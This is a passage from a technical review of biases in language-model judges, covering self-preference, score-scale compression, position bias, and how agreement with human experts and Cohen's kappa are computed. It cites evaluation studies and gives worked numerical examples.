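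They first showed that self-preference can't be measured reliably by comparing the support a judge gives its own family with the support it gives the others, because the result also depends on how strong each family's answers are. Across the four families, this measure followed answer strength almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95. Qwen, which had the strongest answers, seemed strongly biased (16.0 percentage points), while Yi, which had the weakest, seemed not to be biased at all (−0.4).

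Awuni and colleagues then compared how much support different judges gave the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a bias of 7.6 points. Yi's bias was also 7.6 points, with 49.7% support from its own judge and 42.1% from the others. Gemma's bias was 8.4 points and Llama's was 3.4. Controlling for quality with blind human verdicts did not reduce the effect.

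The study also supports the familiarity explanation. The judges' average perplexity was about 2 on text from their own model family and about 4 on text from the others. When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%. They didn't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the effect, since predictable text may have other features that raise its score.

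#### Authorship without style

If familiar wording is the main cause, self-preference should disappear when there is no wording to recognise. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence requirements for a story and had each choose the 20 it considered most useful. The models then judged the selections, without any model writing a story. Each model's habits of selection were recognisable enough that a simple classifier could name the right model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

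Ten judges chose sentences from a common list and then scored the selections without labels. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores, but this preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

Chae and colleagues told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model, regardless of who had made it. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 on a seven-point scale, and those labelled as another model's averaged about 4.5. The true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "your own" label. For six of them, that label raised scores above the unlabelled level and the other label lowered scores below it.

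When Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' names, the average rank bias instead fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The wording of the labels may explain the difference. "Your own" identifies the judge as the author, whereas a name such as GPT-5.6 Sol does so only if the judge recognises the name as its own. Evaluators can avoid the effect of either kind of label by leaving it out, but they can't leave out familiar wording.

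### Which claims of 2023 survive

Zheng and colleagues were right not to draw a conclusion from GPT-4's extra 10% and Claude-v1's extra 25%. Their comparison could not separate self-preference from the judges' other preferences, and later work has shown how much that matters. CoBBLEr's figure of 0.78 is how often GPT-4 chose its own answers, which is not a measure of bias. There is still no good estimate of how much the GPT-4 of 2023 favoured its own answers. On Arena answers, its verdicts favoured its own only slightly more than human verdicts did, and on news summaries the best-controlled test found the opposite of self-preference.

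*G-EVAL*'s suggestion that a model writes and judges by the same standards has held up better. It fits the findings that judges prefer low-perplexity text, favour related models and show no self-preference when they all see sentences from the same list. The broader claim that judges tend to favour their own answers is true of some current judges, but the size and even the direction of the bias depend on the model, the task and the method of measurement.

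Even a modest preference can change a ranking. Awuni and colleagues found an average family bias of 6.7 percentage points, which was larger than eight of the nine gaps in length-controlled win rate between neighbouring models in the top ten of an AlpacaEval leaderboard.

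## Score-scale compression: many answers, few scores

Score-scale compression, in which a judge's scores bunch on a few values, mainly affects single-answer grading. It is easy to confuse with leniency (scoring every answer too high), central tendency (avoiding both ends of the scale) and coarse resolution (using only whole numbers). The table uses invented figures to show how each would affect the scores of six answers on a scale from 1 to 10.

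| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved score | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| Leniency (one point too high) | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Central tendency (halfway to 5.5) | 3.75 | 4.55 | 4.95 | 5.75 | 6.75 | 7.2 |
| Whole numbers only | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Compression | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Leniency doesn't change the gaps between scores, so the ranking stays right even though the scores are wrong. Central tendency halves the gaps and keeps the order, but rounding would then produce two ties. Rounding to whole numbers alone ties only answers that were already close. The judge in the last row gives a 7 to both an answer that deserves 2.0 and one that deserves 4.4.

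Central tendency can compress scores by pushing them together in the middle of the scale, and leniency can do so by pushing good answers against the top. But a judge can also compress scores without any central tendency, for example by giving nearly everything 90 or 95 out of 100.

Correlation with human scores can't show whether a judge is lenient or severe. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe averaged 189 points below. Yet all 12 correlated with the human scores about equally well, at 0.47 to 0.56.

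### Ties and averages in MT-Bench

In Zheng and colleagues' 2023 results, single-answer grading produced more ties than pairwise comparison, although they did not test for compression by name. They converted GPT-4's single scores into pairwise verdicts and compared them with human experts' votes. On the opening questions of MT-Bench, GPT-4 and the expert both named a winner in 739 of 1,280 cases (58%). When GPT-4 compared the two answers directly, both named a winner in 859 of 1,343 cases (64%). The direct comparisons had fewer ties even though the researchers counted a verdict as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the answers.

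The average scores are weaker evidence of compression. They ranged from 2.61 to 8.99, so the judge clearly used more than the top of the scale. GPT-4's average of 8.99 could reflect leniency or good answers. Either way, it leaves little room for a better model to score higher. Such a model could gain at most 1.01 points, less than the 1.05 points between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 (7.94).

### G-EVAL's diagnosis and remedy

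Liu and colleagues described the problem in *G-EVAL* in March 2023. On some tasks, one digit dominated, so the scores varied little and could correlate less with human ratings. The judges also usually returned whole numbers, even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many texts tied.

Their remedy uses information that a single score throws away. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one. If the scale has the scores *s₁* to *s_n*, the expected score is

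*expected score = p(s₁) · s₁ + p(s₂) · s₂ + … + p(s_n) · s_n*

Suppose a judge's most likely score is 4 for each of two answers, but with different probabilities for the other scores.

| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Second answer | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.2 |

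The expected score is 0.40 × 3 + 0.50 × 4 + 0.10 × 5 = 3.7 for the first answer and 0.10 × 3 + 0.60 × 4 + 0.30 × 5 = 4.2 for the second. The most probable score is 4 for both answers, but the expected score also reflects the higher probability of a 3 for the first and of a 5 for the second.

GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by sampling 20 scores for each text at a temperature of 1. Twenty samples are enough to rank the two answers above, since sampling error would reverse their order only about once in 200 tries. If their expected scores were 0.1 apart, it would reverse them about three times in ten.

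Using the probabilities raised GPT-4's average Spearman correlation with human ratings of news summaries only slightly, from 0.502 to 0.514. For GPT-3.5, the correlation rose from 0.346 to 0.401.

On Kendall's tau, another measure of how similarly two raters rank things, GPT-4 did worse with the probabilities (0.418) than without (0.446). Liu and colleagues attributed this to the way the measure handles ties. For example, if a judge orders six of ten pairs correctly and ties the other four, and the human ratings have no ties, the version of tau that adjusts for ties is 6 / √(6 × 10) = 0.77. If the judge then breaks the four ties by guessing and gets two right, tau falls to (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.60, although the judge has the same information as before. Three correct guesses would raise it to 0.80. GPT-4's lower figure therefore suggests that many of the distinctions it recovered were unreliable,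 but doesn't prove that the remedy did harm.

Later studies mostly support the remedy. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that taking the most likely score produced more ties than any other method tested, and that methods giving continuous scores were more accurate. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scores computed from the whole distribution usually beat a single decoded score.

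*G-EVAL*'s prompt asked for only a score. *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) found that ChatGPT's ratings correlated better with human ratings when it also had to explain them. This improvement may be hard to combine with averaging over score probabilities, though, because an explanation written before the score can determine the score, leaving almost no spread in the probabilities.

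### Finer scales and favourite numbers

A scale from 1 to 100, which could reduce ties between whole-number scores, produced far fewer than 100 useful levels in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated news summaries on this scale. Most of the 64,000 scores were between 70 and 100, and the models hardly used the range from 1 to 60. They also preferred round numbers, giving 90 and 95 far more often than 92.

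The researchers then compared several scales by how well GPT-4's scores matched expert ratings. For each scale, they tried a single score at temperature 0 and the average of ten scores at temperature 1, which approximates the expected score. The table gives Kendall's tau, averaged over four qualities.

| Scale | Single score | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1 to 5, in steps of a third | 0.413 | 0.392 |
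| 1 to 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

The 1-to-10 scale did best. Going to 100 values lost about half of its gain over the 1-to-5 scale. Averaging helped only on the coarsest scale, and Stureborg and colleagues suspected that the higher temperature hurt results on the others. Averaging also removes ties, which can lower tau by itself, so the table doesn't show that expected scores are useless on a ten-point scale.

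#### Anchoring between scores

A judge can also compress its scores across qualities, so that one score largely predicts another. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 score each summary for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance in one reply, in that order. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores. The coherence score therefore accounted for 96% of the variation in the consistency score for GPT-4 (the squared correlation), compared with 10% for humans.

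Stureborg and colleagues called this anchoring, because a language model generates each score with the earlier ones in its context. When they moved coherence from first to last in the list, GPT-3.5's agreement with experts on coherence fell from 0.400 to 0.368, with the lowest value (0.359) in third place. An overall impression that affects every score could also explain much of the high correlation. Whatever the cause, four scores in one reply are not independent judgements. Sunkavalli found that scoring each quality in a separate call roughly halved the excess correlation between scores in a group of cheaper models.

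### The same scale with different numbers

Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the numbers attached to a scale's descriptions affect which description a judge chooses. Small Llama and Qwen models rated the coherence of news summaries on the same five-point scale, numbered 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7.

On the 2–6 scale, the Llama models mostly gave a 4, the midpoint, while two of the Qwen models mostly gave a 2, the lowest possible score. On the 0–4 scale, the Qwen models again leaned towards 2, which was now the midpoint, even though people most often chose 3. Central tendency can't explain the Qwen models' preference for 2, because it held whether 2 was the lowest score or the midpoint.

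Fujinuma's correction, contrastive decoding, relies on models from the same family having similar habits. It replaces the larger model's log-probability for each score with

*adjusted value = log p_large − λ · log p_small*

where *λ* controls how much of the small model's preference to subtract. If both models favour 2 regardless of the text, much of that preference cancels out. The table gives the Spearman correlation with human ratings before and after the correction, which used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 3 billion as the small models.

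| Scale | Llama 3.1 8B | Corrected | Qwen2.5 14B | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.384 | 0.363 | 0.452 | 0.458 |
| 1–5 | 0.309 | 0.390 | 0.468 | 0.470 |
| 2–6 | 0.257 | 0.337 | 0.313 | 0.426 |
| 3–7 | 0.426 | 0.408 | 0.336 | 0.398 |

The correction helped most on the 2–6 scale, where both uncorrected models did worst. It slightly worsened Llama's results on two scales where it was already doing well. Fujinuma tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest judges of 2025.

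Newer models also favour particular numbers. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade its own answers to 2,284 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the top score 78.9% of the time. Many of those answers may have deserved it, so this alone doesn't establish compression. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, however, its most common score was 7.0, which converts to 80 out of 100, apparently because 7.0 is a round number.

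Telling GPT-5-mini to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer largely solved the problem in mathematics. The share of scores that differed from those on the 0–5 scale by more than 10 points out of 100 fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On the open-ended questions of the Arena-Hard benchmark, that share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

Changing the grading scale affects scores even when both scales are ordinary, unlike one from 6.2 to 7.2. Switching from 0–5 to 0–100 moved 5.0% of the mathematics scores and 24.2% of the scores on a test of following instructions by more than 10 points.

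#### Reversed scales

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, reversed the five-point scale. It kept the description of each level but changed "5 = excellent" to "1 = excellent". A score *s* on the reversed scale converts back to *6 − s*, so a judge that follows the descriptions should end up with the same score either way.

Some disagreement is just noise, so the researchers also ran the normal scale twice. Their measure of scale-direction bias is

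*deficit = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run*

In 34 of 35 results, from seven judges on five benchmarks, the judge matched its own scores less often on a reversed scale than when it repeated the original scoring. On news summaries, Gemma 4 31B repeated its scores 97.7% of the time but matched them only 80.8% of the time on the reversed scale, a deficit of 16.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 matched its scores about as often on the reversed scale (81.9%), but its deficit was only about 4 points because it repeated its scores just 86.2% of the time. The two judges would seem similarly robust if only their agreement after the reversal were compared.

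The direction of the scale could also change how models ranked. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rankings from the normal and reversed scales on the BiGGen-Bench benchmark had a Kendall correlation of only 0.286. Reversing the scale changed which system came first for two of the seven judges.

The proposed remedy is to average the normal score with the converted reversed score. Agreement with human ratings on individual answers rose in 13 of 14 cases. Accuracy on benchmarks of paired answers rose in 17 of 21, though some of that gain may come from having fewer ties, because averaging two whole numbers allows half points. Averaging also cannot restore differences that are missing from both sets of scores. If a judge gives every answer a 4 on both scales, every average is (4 + 2) / 2 = 3, so the scores are no longer too high but the answers still tie.

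### Do judges avoid the ends of the scale?

The best-documented recent case of central tendency comes from medicine. In the Clock Drawing Test, a screening test for cognitive impairment, a patient draws a clock face and a clinician scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had GPT-5 and other models score 597 drawings, about 100 for each score. The task is the same as single-answer grading with a rubric, except that the models rated people's drawings instead of a language model's output.

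GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, but that figure obscures its errors at both ends of the scale. Of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, it gave 57 a score of 1. Of the 100 that deserved a 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same pattern more strongly.

Part of this pattern is unavoidable. A drawing that deserves a 0 can only be scored correctly or too high, so any imperfect rater will seem to pull extreme scores towards the middle. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model trained on human scores from the same test. Errors towards the middle made up 34.0% of GPT-5's scores and 25.6% of the trained model's. The difference is statistically significant, but much smaller than GPT-5's results at the extremes would suggest.

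GPT-5 also scored 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4 as 5s, which is more 5s than it gave to the drawings that deserved them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that GPT-5 was able to give top scores but tended not to. The result could also mean that it couldn't tell the two kinds of drawing apart. Stretching the scores can correct a judge that is merely cautious, but not one that can't distinguish the drawings.

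Adding 30 scored examples to the prompt raised GPT-5's accuracy from 22% to 52% on the best drawings, but only from 35% to 41% on the worst. Removing the medical language, in case it was making the model cautious, lowered its accuracy on the best drawings to 5%.

#### A trap in measuring compression

In essay grading, Sunkavalli's 12 judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. This seems to show even stronger compression, though sorting essays by a noisy human score produces the same pattern by itself, through regression to the mean. The highest-scored essays include some that the human grader overrated, so a second grader will tend to score them lower even if neither grader compresses the scale.

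To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli used four sets of English essays that two trained people had scored independently. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by quality using one person's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other's. Compression remained in two sets, was absent in one and reversed in the fourth, where the judges spread their scores more widely than the second person did. Whether compression appears therefore depends on the essays and the scoring guide.

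*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that when an essay's human score rose by one point, the scores from judges using a rubric rose by 0.29 to 0.44 points on average. Noise in the human scores also lowers this slope, but the benchmark slope for one human rating against another was 0.50, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the judges' lower figures.

### What compression does to close rankings

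Compressing the scale damages a ranking when it shrinks the gaps between answers but not the judge's random error. If both halve, the order of the models and the certainty about it stay the same.

Suppose two models deserve average scores 0.3 points apart on a test of 80 questions, and the random error in the difference between their scores is one point per question. Averaging reduces that error to 0.11, so the worse model comes out ahead about 0.4% of the time. If compression cuts the gap to 0.12 and leaves the error unchanged, the worse model comes out ahead about 14% of the time. Restoring the original certainty would take 500 questions instead of 80.

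Uneven compression can reverse a ranking no matter how many questions there are. If one model's answers deserve 10 and 6 and another's deserve 7.5 and 7.5, the first model is better on average, by 8 to 7.5. A judge that never scores above 8 gives the first model's answers 8 and 6, an average of 7, and ranks that model second.

Rounding to whole numbers harms individual comparisons more than averages. If two models' answers to a question deserve 7.6 and 8.4, both get an 8, but on other questions their answers will often round to different scores, so the models' averages still differ. Averaging doesn't help in this way when the judge gives nearly every answer an 8. Pairwise comparison forces the judge to choose between close answers, but those are also the pairs in which the order of the answers is most likely to decide the winner.

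### When an expected score doesn't help

Expected scores can distinguish two answers only if the judge assigns them different score probabilities. If the judge gives both answers a 4 with 99% probability, their expected scores will be almost the same, even if the answers differ in quality. Sampling the judge more often estimates those expected scores more precisely but doesn't widen the gap between them.

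*TrustJudge* (2025) proves that different probability distributions can have the same most likely score, and that the expected score can distinguish such distributions. But different distributions can also have the same expected score. For example, the expected score is 4 whether a judge assigns all its probability to 4 or splits it equally between 3 and 5, though the split might reflect uncertainty about whether a crucial claim is true.

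The probabilities also reflect the judge's bias toward certain numbers. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) corrects the expected score for this bias. It estimates the bias by having the model generate random numbers, then uses the estimate to adjust the model's score probabilities.

Using the expected score does not eliminate central tendency. If a judge gives an excellent answer a 5 with 70% probability and a 4 with 30%, the expected score is 4.7. It can reach 5 only if the judge gives every other score zero probability.

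Calibration against human scores can correct leniency and stretch a narrow range. Using 100 human-scored essays, Sunkavalli reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 160 by shifting each judge's scores up or down, and to 154 by stretching them as well. But any such conversion gives tied answers the same new score, so it can't separate them.

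## Why high agreement with people did not rule out bias

The main argument for trusting GPT-4 as a judge in 2023 was that it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. Zheng and colleagues compared its verdicts on MT-Bench with those of human experts. When both named a winner, GPT-4 and an expert chose the same answer 85% of the time on the opening questions, and two experts did so 81% of the time. On the follow-up questions, the figures were 85% and 82%. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) repeated the comparison in July, when the group published the experts' votes.

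When experts disagreed with GPT-4's vote, the researchers also showed them its explanation. The experts called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This is weaker evidence, because GPT-4 could argue plausibly for either side, as it did in the etiquette example. A fair test would also have shown experts an argument for the other answer when they agreed with GPT-4.

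### How the researchers computed agreement

Six models, from GPT-4 down to the raw LLaMA-13B, answered the 80 questions. Fifty-eight experts, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes. Zheng and colleagues defined agreement between two kinds of judge as the probability that randomly chosen judges, one of each kind, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. Agreement among the experts is the probability that two different experts give the same verdict.

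Agreement was calculated in two ways. The first includes all verdicts and counts a verdict that changed with the order of the answers as a tie, so judges choosing at random would agree 33% of the time. The second includes only the cases in which both sides named a winner, so random judges would agree 50% of the time. The table gives the results for the opening questions, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

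| Compared with an expert | All verdicts | Winners only | Share kept in "winners only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 63% (721) | 81% (479) | 66% |
| GPT-4, comparing pairs | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) | 64% |
| GPT-4, grading single answers | 60% (1,280) | 85% (739) | 58% |
| Claude-v1, comparing pairs | 54% (1,341) | 85% (648) | 48% |

All three judges score 85% in the "winners only" column, but their scores differ by up to 12 percentage points when the other verdicts count too.

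### Why 81% is a low bar

Human error affects both votes when two experts are compared, but only one when an expert is compared with a model judge. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so their agreement is one third. If GPT-4 votes A, it agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement is two thirds, which is higher than the human figure just because it voted with the majority.

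Suppose each expert independently picks the more popular answer with probability *p*. Then

*agreement between two experts = p² + (1 − p)²*

*agreement between an expert and a judge that always picks the popular answer = p*

Agreement of 81% between experts implies that the probability *p* of an expert picking the more popular answer is about 0.89. A judge that always picked the popular answer would therefore agree with an expert 89% of the time. GPT-4's 85% is about halfway between the experts' 81% and that maximum, which implies that it picked the popular answer on about 94% of these pairs. This is a good result, but it covers only the pairs on which both GPT-4 and the expert named a winner.

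Zheng and colleagues estimated the ceiling on agreement by comparing individual experts with the majority of experts. Agreement was 90% for verdicts with a winner and 81% for all verdicts. Both figures are slightly too high because each expert's own vote counted towards the majority. GPT-4 was 5 points below the ceiling for verdicts with a winner and 15 points below it for all verdicts.

A mismatched comparison can make a judge seem better than people when it is worse. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had five judges and three people rate answers in Indian languages. On whether an answer met the requirements of the task, a judge's scores correlated with one person's at 0.418 on average, below the 0.474 between two people. Comparing the judges with the average of all three people raised their correlation to 0.519, above the figure for two people, because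 averaging removes some of the noise in individual people's scores.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a fairer comparison in *AltRA-Test*, replacing one person's label on each item with the model's and testing whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a small margin. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each used its best prompt.

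### What Claude-v1's 85% leaves out

In the position test, Claude-v1 gave the same verdict after the two answers were swapped in only 23.8% of pairs. Yet when Claude-v1 and the experts both named a winner, they agreed 85% of the time, the same rate as for GPT-4. That rate covers fewer of Claude-v1's comparisons (648 of 1,341) than of GPT-4's (859 of 1,343).

The published figures allow a rough estimate of what happened in the rest. Two experts agreed in about 454 of their 721 comparisons and named the same winner in 388 of these, so both must have declared a tie in the other 66. That implies about 21% of the experts' votes were ties. If that rate holds for all the votes, the experts named a winner in about 1,055 of the comparisons with each model. The table shows what the other judge did when an expert named a winner.

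| Other judge | Same winner | Opposite winner | No winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 68% | 16% | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 12% | 19% |
| Claude-v1 | 52% | 9% | 39% |

Claude-v1 rarely contradicted the experts, but it often failed to name a winner. GPT-4 did about as well as a second expert, which supports the 2023 defence. But no one could have told from the 85% figure alone that the defence held for GPT-4 and not for Claude-v1.

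Dropping the conflicting verdicts also makes the test easier for a biased judge. Position bias mostly reverses verdicts on close pairs, so the remaining pairs tend to have a clear winner that people can also recognise. Suppose half the pairs are close and half are clear, and a judge without position bias agrees with an expert on 70% of the close pairs and 95% of the clear ones. Its score is 82.5%. If position bias makes its verdicts conflict on every close pair, only the clear pairs count and its score rises to 95%.

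Agreement with Chatbot Arena voters also depended on which verdicts were counted. When both sides named a winner, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 87% of the time, Claude-v1 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With all verdicts included, the figures were 64%, 53% and 54%. Zheng and colleagues explained that the weaker judges did well when they gave a definite answer, but gave fewer definite answers.

The 85% also describes a judge that saw every pair in both orders, so it doesn't apply to GPT-4 run only once per pair.

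### Easy pairs

GPT-4's agreement with people on which model won rose from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. The 85% average therefore depends on which models are in the test. The MT-Bench comparison included LLaMA-13B and Alpaca-13B, which usually lost, and a test of only closely matched models would probably have produced a lower figure.

The human agreement figures also depend on the material, so one can't carry them over to another task, though researchers still do. *MindTailor* (2026), which describes a system for emotional support, used the 63% and 81% from MT-Bench as reference points for its own judges.

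A judge that agreed with people on one set of texts can fail on a later one. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used a judge that had agreed strongly with people when its developers first tested it. On stories by newer models, the judge preferred those by reasoning models 98.3% of the time, while people preferred them 55.2%.

### When people share the bias

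A bias that people and judges share raises their agreement. Suppose an expert and a judge each pick the better answer 70% of the time, with independent errors. They would then agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs. If both instead always picked the longer answer, they would agree on 100%, even when the longer answer was worse.

People and models share some biases. Both prefer longer answers, and Wu and Aji found that the order of the answers also affected both human and model judges. Running each comparison in both orders protects a model judge from its own position bias but does not correct errors in the human votes.

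Some researchers define bias in a way that excludes errors that judges share with people. Soumik described bias as a systematic preference that human readers do not share. By that definition, a judge that rewarded false statements would be unbiased if people rewarded them too. To check whether the judges' preference for headings, bullet points and bold type was legitimate, Soumik showed 30 pairs to people, who agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely more than chance.

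Correcting a shared bias could make a judge look worse. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) points out that removing a feature that both people and models value may reduce their agreement. It therefore recommends correcting judges relative to human preferences when the aim is to match people. When the aim is to find the better answer, a correction may improve the judge while lowering its agreement with people.

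### Rankings of clearly different models

The case for language-model judges was strongest on rankings. Zheng and colleagues plotted the average win rates of six models on MT-Bench and nine in Chatbot Arena, and the judges' curves closely followed those of people. But the judges could have produced these curves while getting many individual verdicts wrong. Errors that affect all models about equally mostly cancel out in a ranking, and the gap between GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B was far too large for a moderate bias to reverse.

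Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, found that even poor judges can rank models well. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and the judges marked each answer right or wrong. The small Mistral 7B model ranked the nine almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A program that only searched each answer for the reference text reached 0.99. On individual answers, though, both agreed with people much less than the best judges did.

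A correct ranking of very different models is useful, but it is weak evidence that a judge is unbiased or that its scores are accurate. A judge might agree with people on 90 of 100 answers. If it wrongly accepts the other ten, the evaluated model's score will be ten points too high. If it wrongly accepts five and wrongly rejects five, the score will be right.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, *(pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*, corrects the observed agreement *pₒ* for the agreement expected by chance, *pₑ*. To calculate *pₑ*, one multiplies the two raters' frequencies for each possible verdict and adds up the products. The invented example below shows the verdicts of an expert and a judge on 100 pairs.

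| | Judge: A | Judge: B | Judge: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: A | 33 | 6 | 1 | 40 |
| Expert: B | 6 | 33 | 1 | 40 |
| Expert: tie | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 48 | 48 | 4 | 100 |

They give the same verdict on 33 + 33 + 2 = 68 pairs, so *pₒ* is 0.68. The chance agreement is

*pₑ = 0.40 × 0.48 + 0.40 × 0.48 + 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.392*

and kappa is (0.68 − 0.392) / (1 − 0.392) = 0.47.

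Dropping every pair with a tie leaves 78 pairs, and the two agree on 66 of them, or 85%. Chance agreement is then 0.5 and kappa is 0.69. With ties included, the same 100 verdicts give 68% agreement and a kappa of 0.47. Here, the choice of which verdicts to include matters as much as the correction for chance.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the ratings fall into one category. If two people each say "yes" 95% of the time, they will agree on 90.5% of cases by chance. If they actually agree on 92%, kappa is only 0.16. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports chance-corrected agreement of just 0.09 to 0.14 for people who mostly agreed, because nearly all their ratings were at the top of the scale.

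Kappa does not detect a shared bias either. If an expert and a judge both always chose the longer answer, their kappa would be 1.

### The June 2026 audit of 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity*, by Norman, Rivera and Hughes, tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgements. The judges included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with built-in reasoning switched off or limited where possible. On 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement with the experts was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, with a raw agreement of 84.9%.

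Chance agreement can explain only part of the gap between the raw agreement of 85% on MT-Bench and the kappa of about 0.48, though the researchers attribute the gap to it. They put chance agreement at about one third, so a raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78. Their kappa is lower probably because they left the experts' ties out of the raw figure but seem to have kept them in kappa. A kappa of 0.48 would require an agreement of about 65% over all verdicts, very close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4. Of the 37 points between 85% and 0.48, about 20 would then come from including the ties and 17 from correcting for chance.

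High agreement on MT-Bench was also weak evidence that a judge could recognise a correct answer. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly the same raw agreement there, at 83.2% and 84.8%, but on JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness, GPT-4o scored 66.7% and Opus 95.6%.

The audit found almost no verbosity bias. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. This is surprisingly low, since longer answers had also tended to win with human experts on MT-Bench, and these judges usually agreed with the experts. The measure may have missed a preference for length, and it doesn't hold quality constant. Norman and colleagues caution that they used only one prompt and one measure, so the result does not show that the bias has disappeared.

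Even judges that almost always repeated their verdicts had position bias. The researchers measured repeatability on a scale where 1 is perfect, and position bias as how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for repeatability but had a position bias of 0.192, so the first answer won either 69% or 31% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for repeatability and had a position bias of 0.125.

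Measuring agreement with the experts did not expose the bias either. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with them 82.5% of the time (kappa 0.437). Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose position bias was only 0.002, agreed 82.9% of the time (kappa 0.447).

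## Which biases the fine-grained criteria were designed to counter

Fine-grained criteria replace one overall impression with separate, stated requirements that a judge applies one by one. Most of the researchers who developed them in 2023 and 2024 were trying to solve problems other than the biases of single-score judges. Some wanted scores that a reader could interpret, and others wanted judges that agreed with one another or cost less than GPT-4. Criteria can also reduce a bias they weren't designed to counter, so one has to distinguish the designers' stated aims from the effects they measured.

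### A reference answer for mathematics

Zheng and colleagues cut GPT-4's failures in judging mathematics from 14 of 20 judgements to 3 by giving it a reference answer. This was an early concrete criterion, since it gave the judge a particular result to check against instead of a general instruction to consider accuracy.

Telling GPT-4 to solve each problem itself before grading, within the same prompt, reduced its grading failures from 14 of 20 to 6. But GPT-4 could see the chatbots' answers while it worked, and it often made exactly the same mistakes. Having it solve the problem in a separate call, without those answers, reduced the failures to 3. The difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance, but the difference between 14 and 3 is much harder to explain that way.

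Zheng and colleagues listed weak grading of mathematics and reasoning as a limitation separate from position bias, verbosity bias and self-preference. They used reference answers to address only that limitation. Reference answers also work best for questions with a definite solution, which a request for a travel post about Hawaii doesn't have.

### Separate scores for separate skills

*FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, July 2023) replaced the overall score with scores for particular skills, mainly to make evaluation more interpretable. An overall score doesn't show what an answer does well or badly, and different instructions call for different skills.

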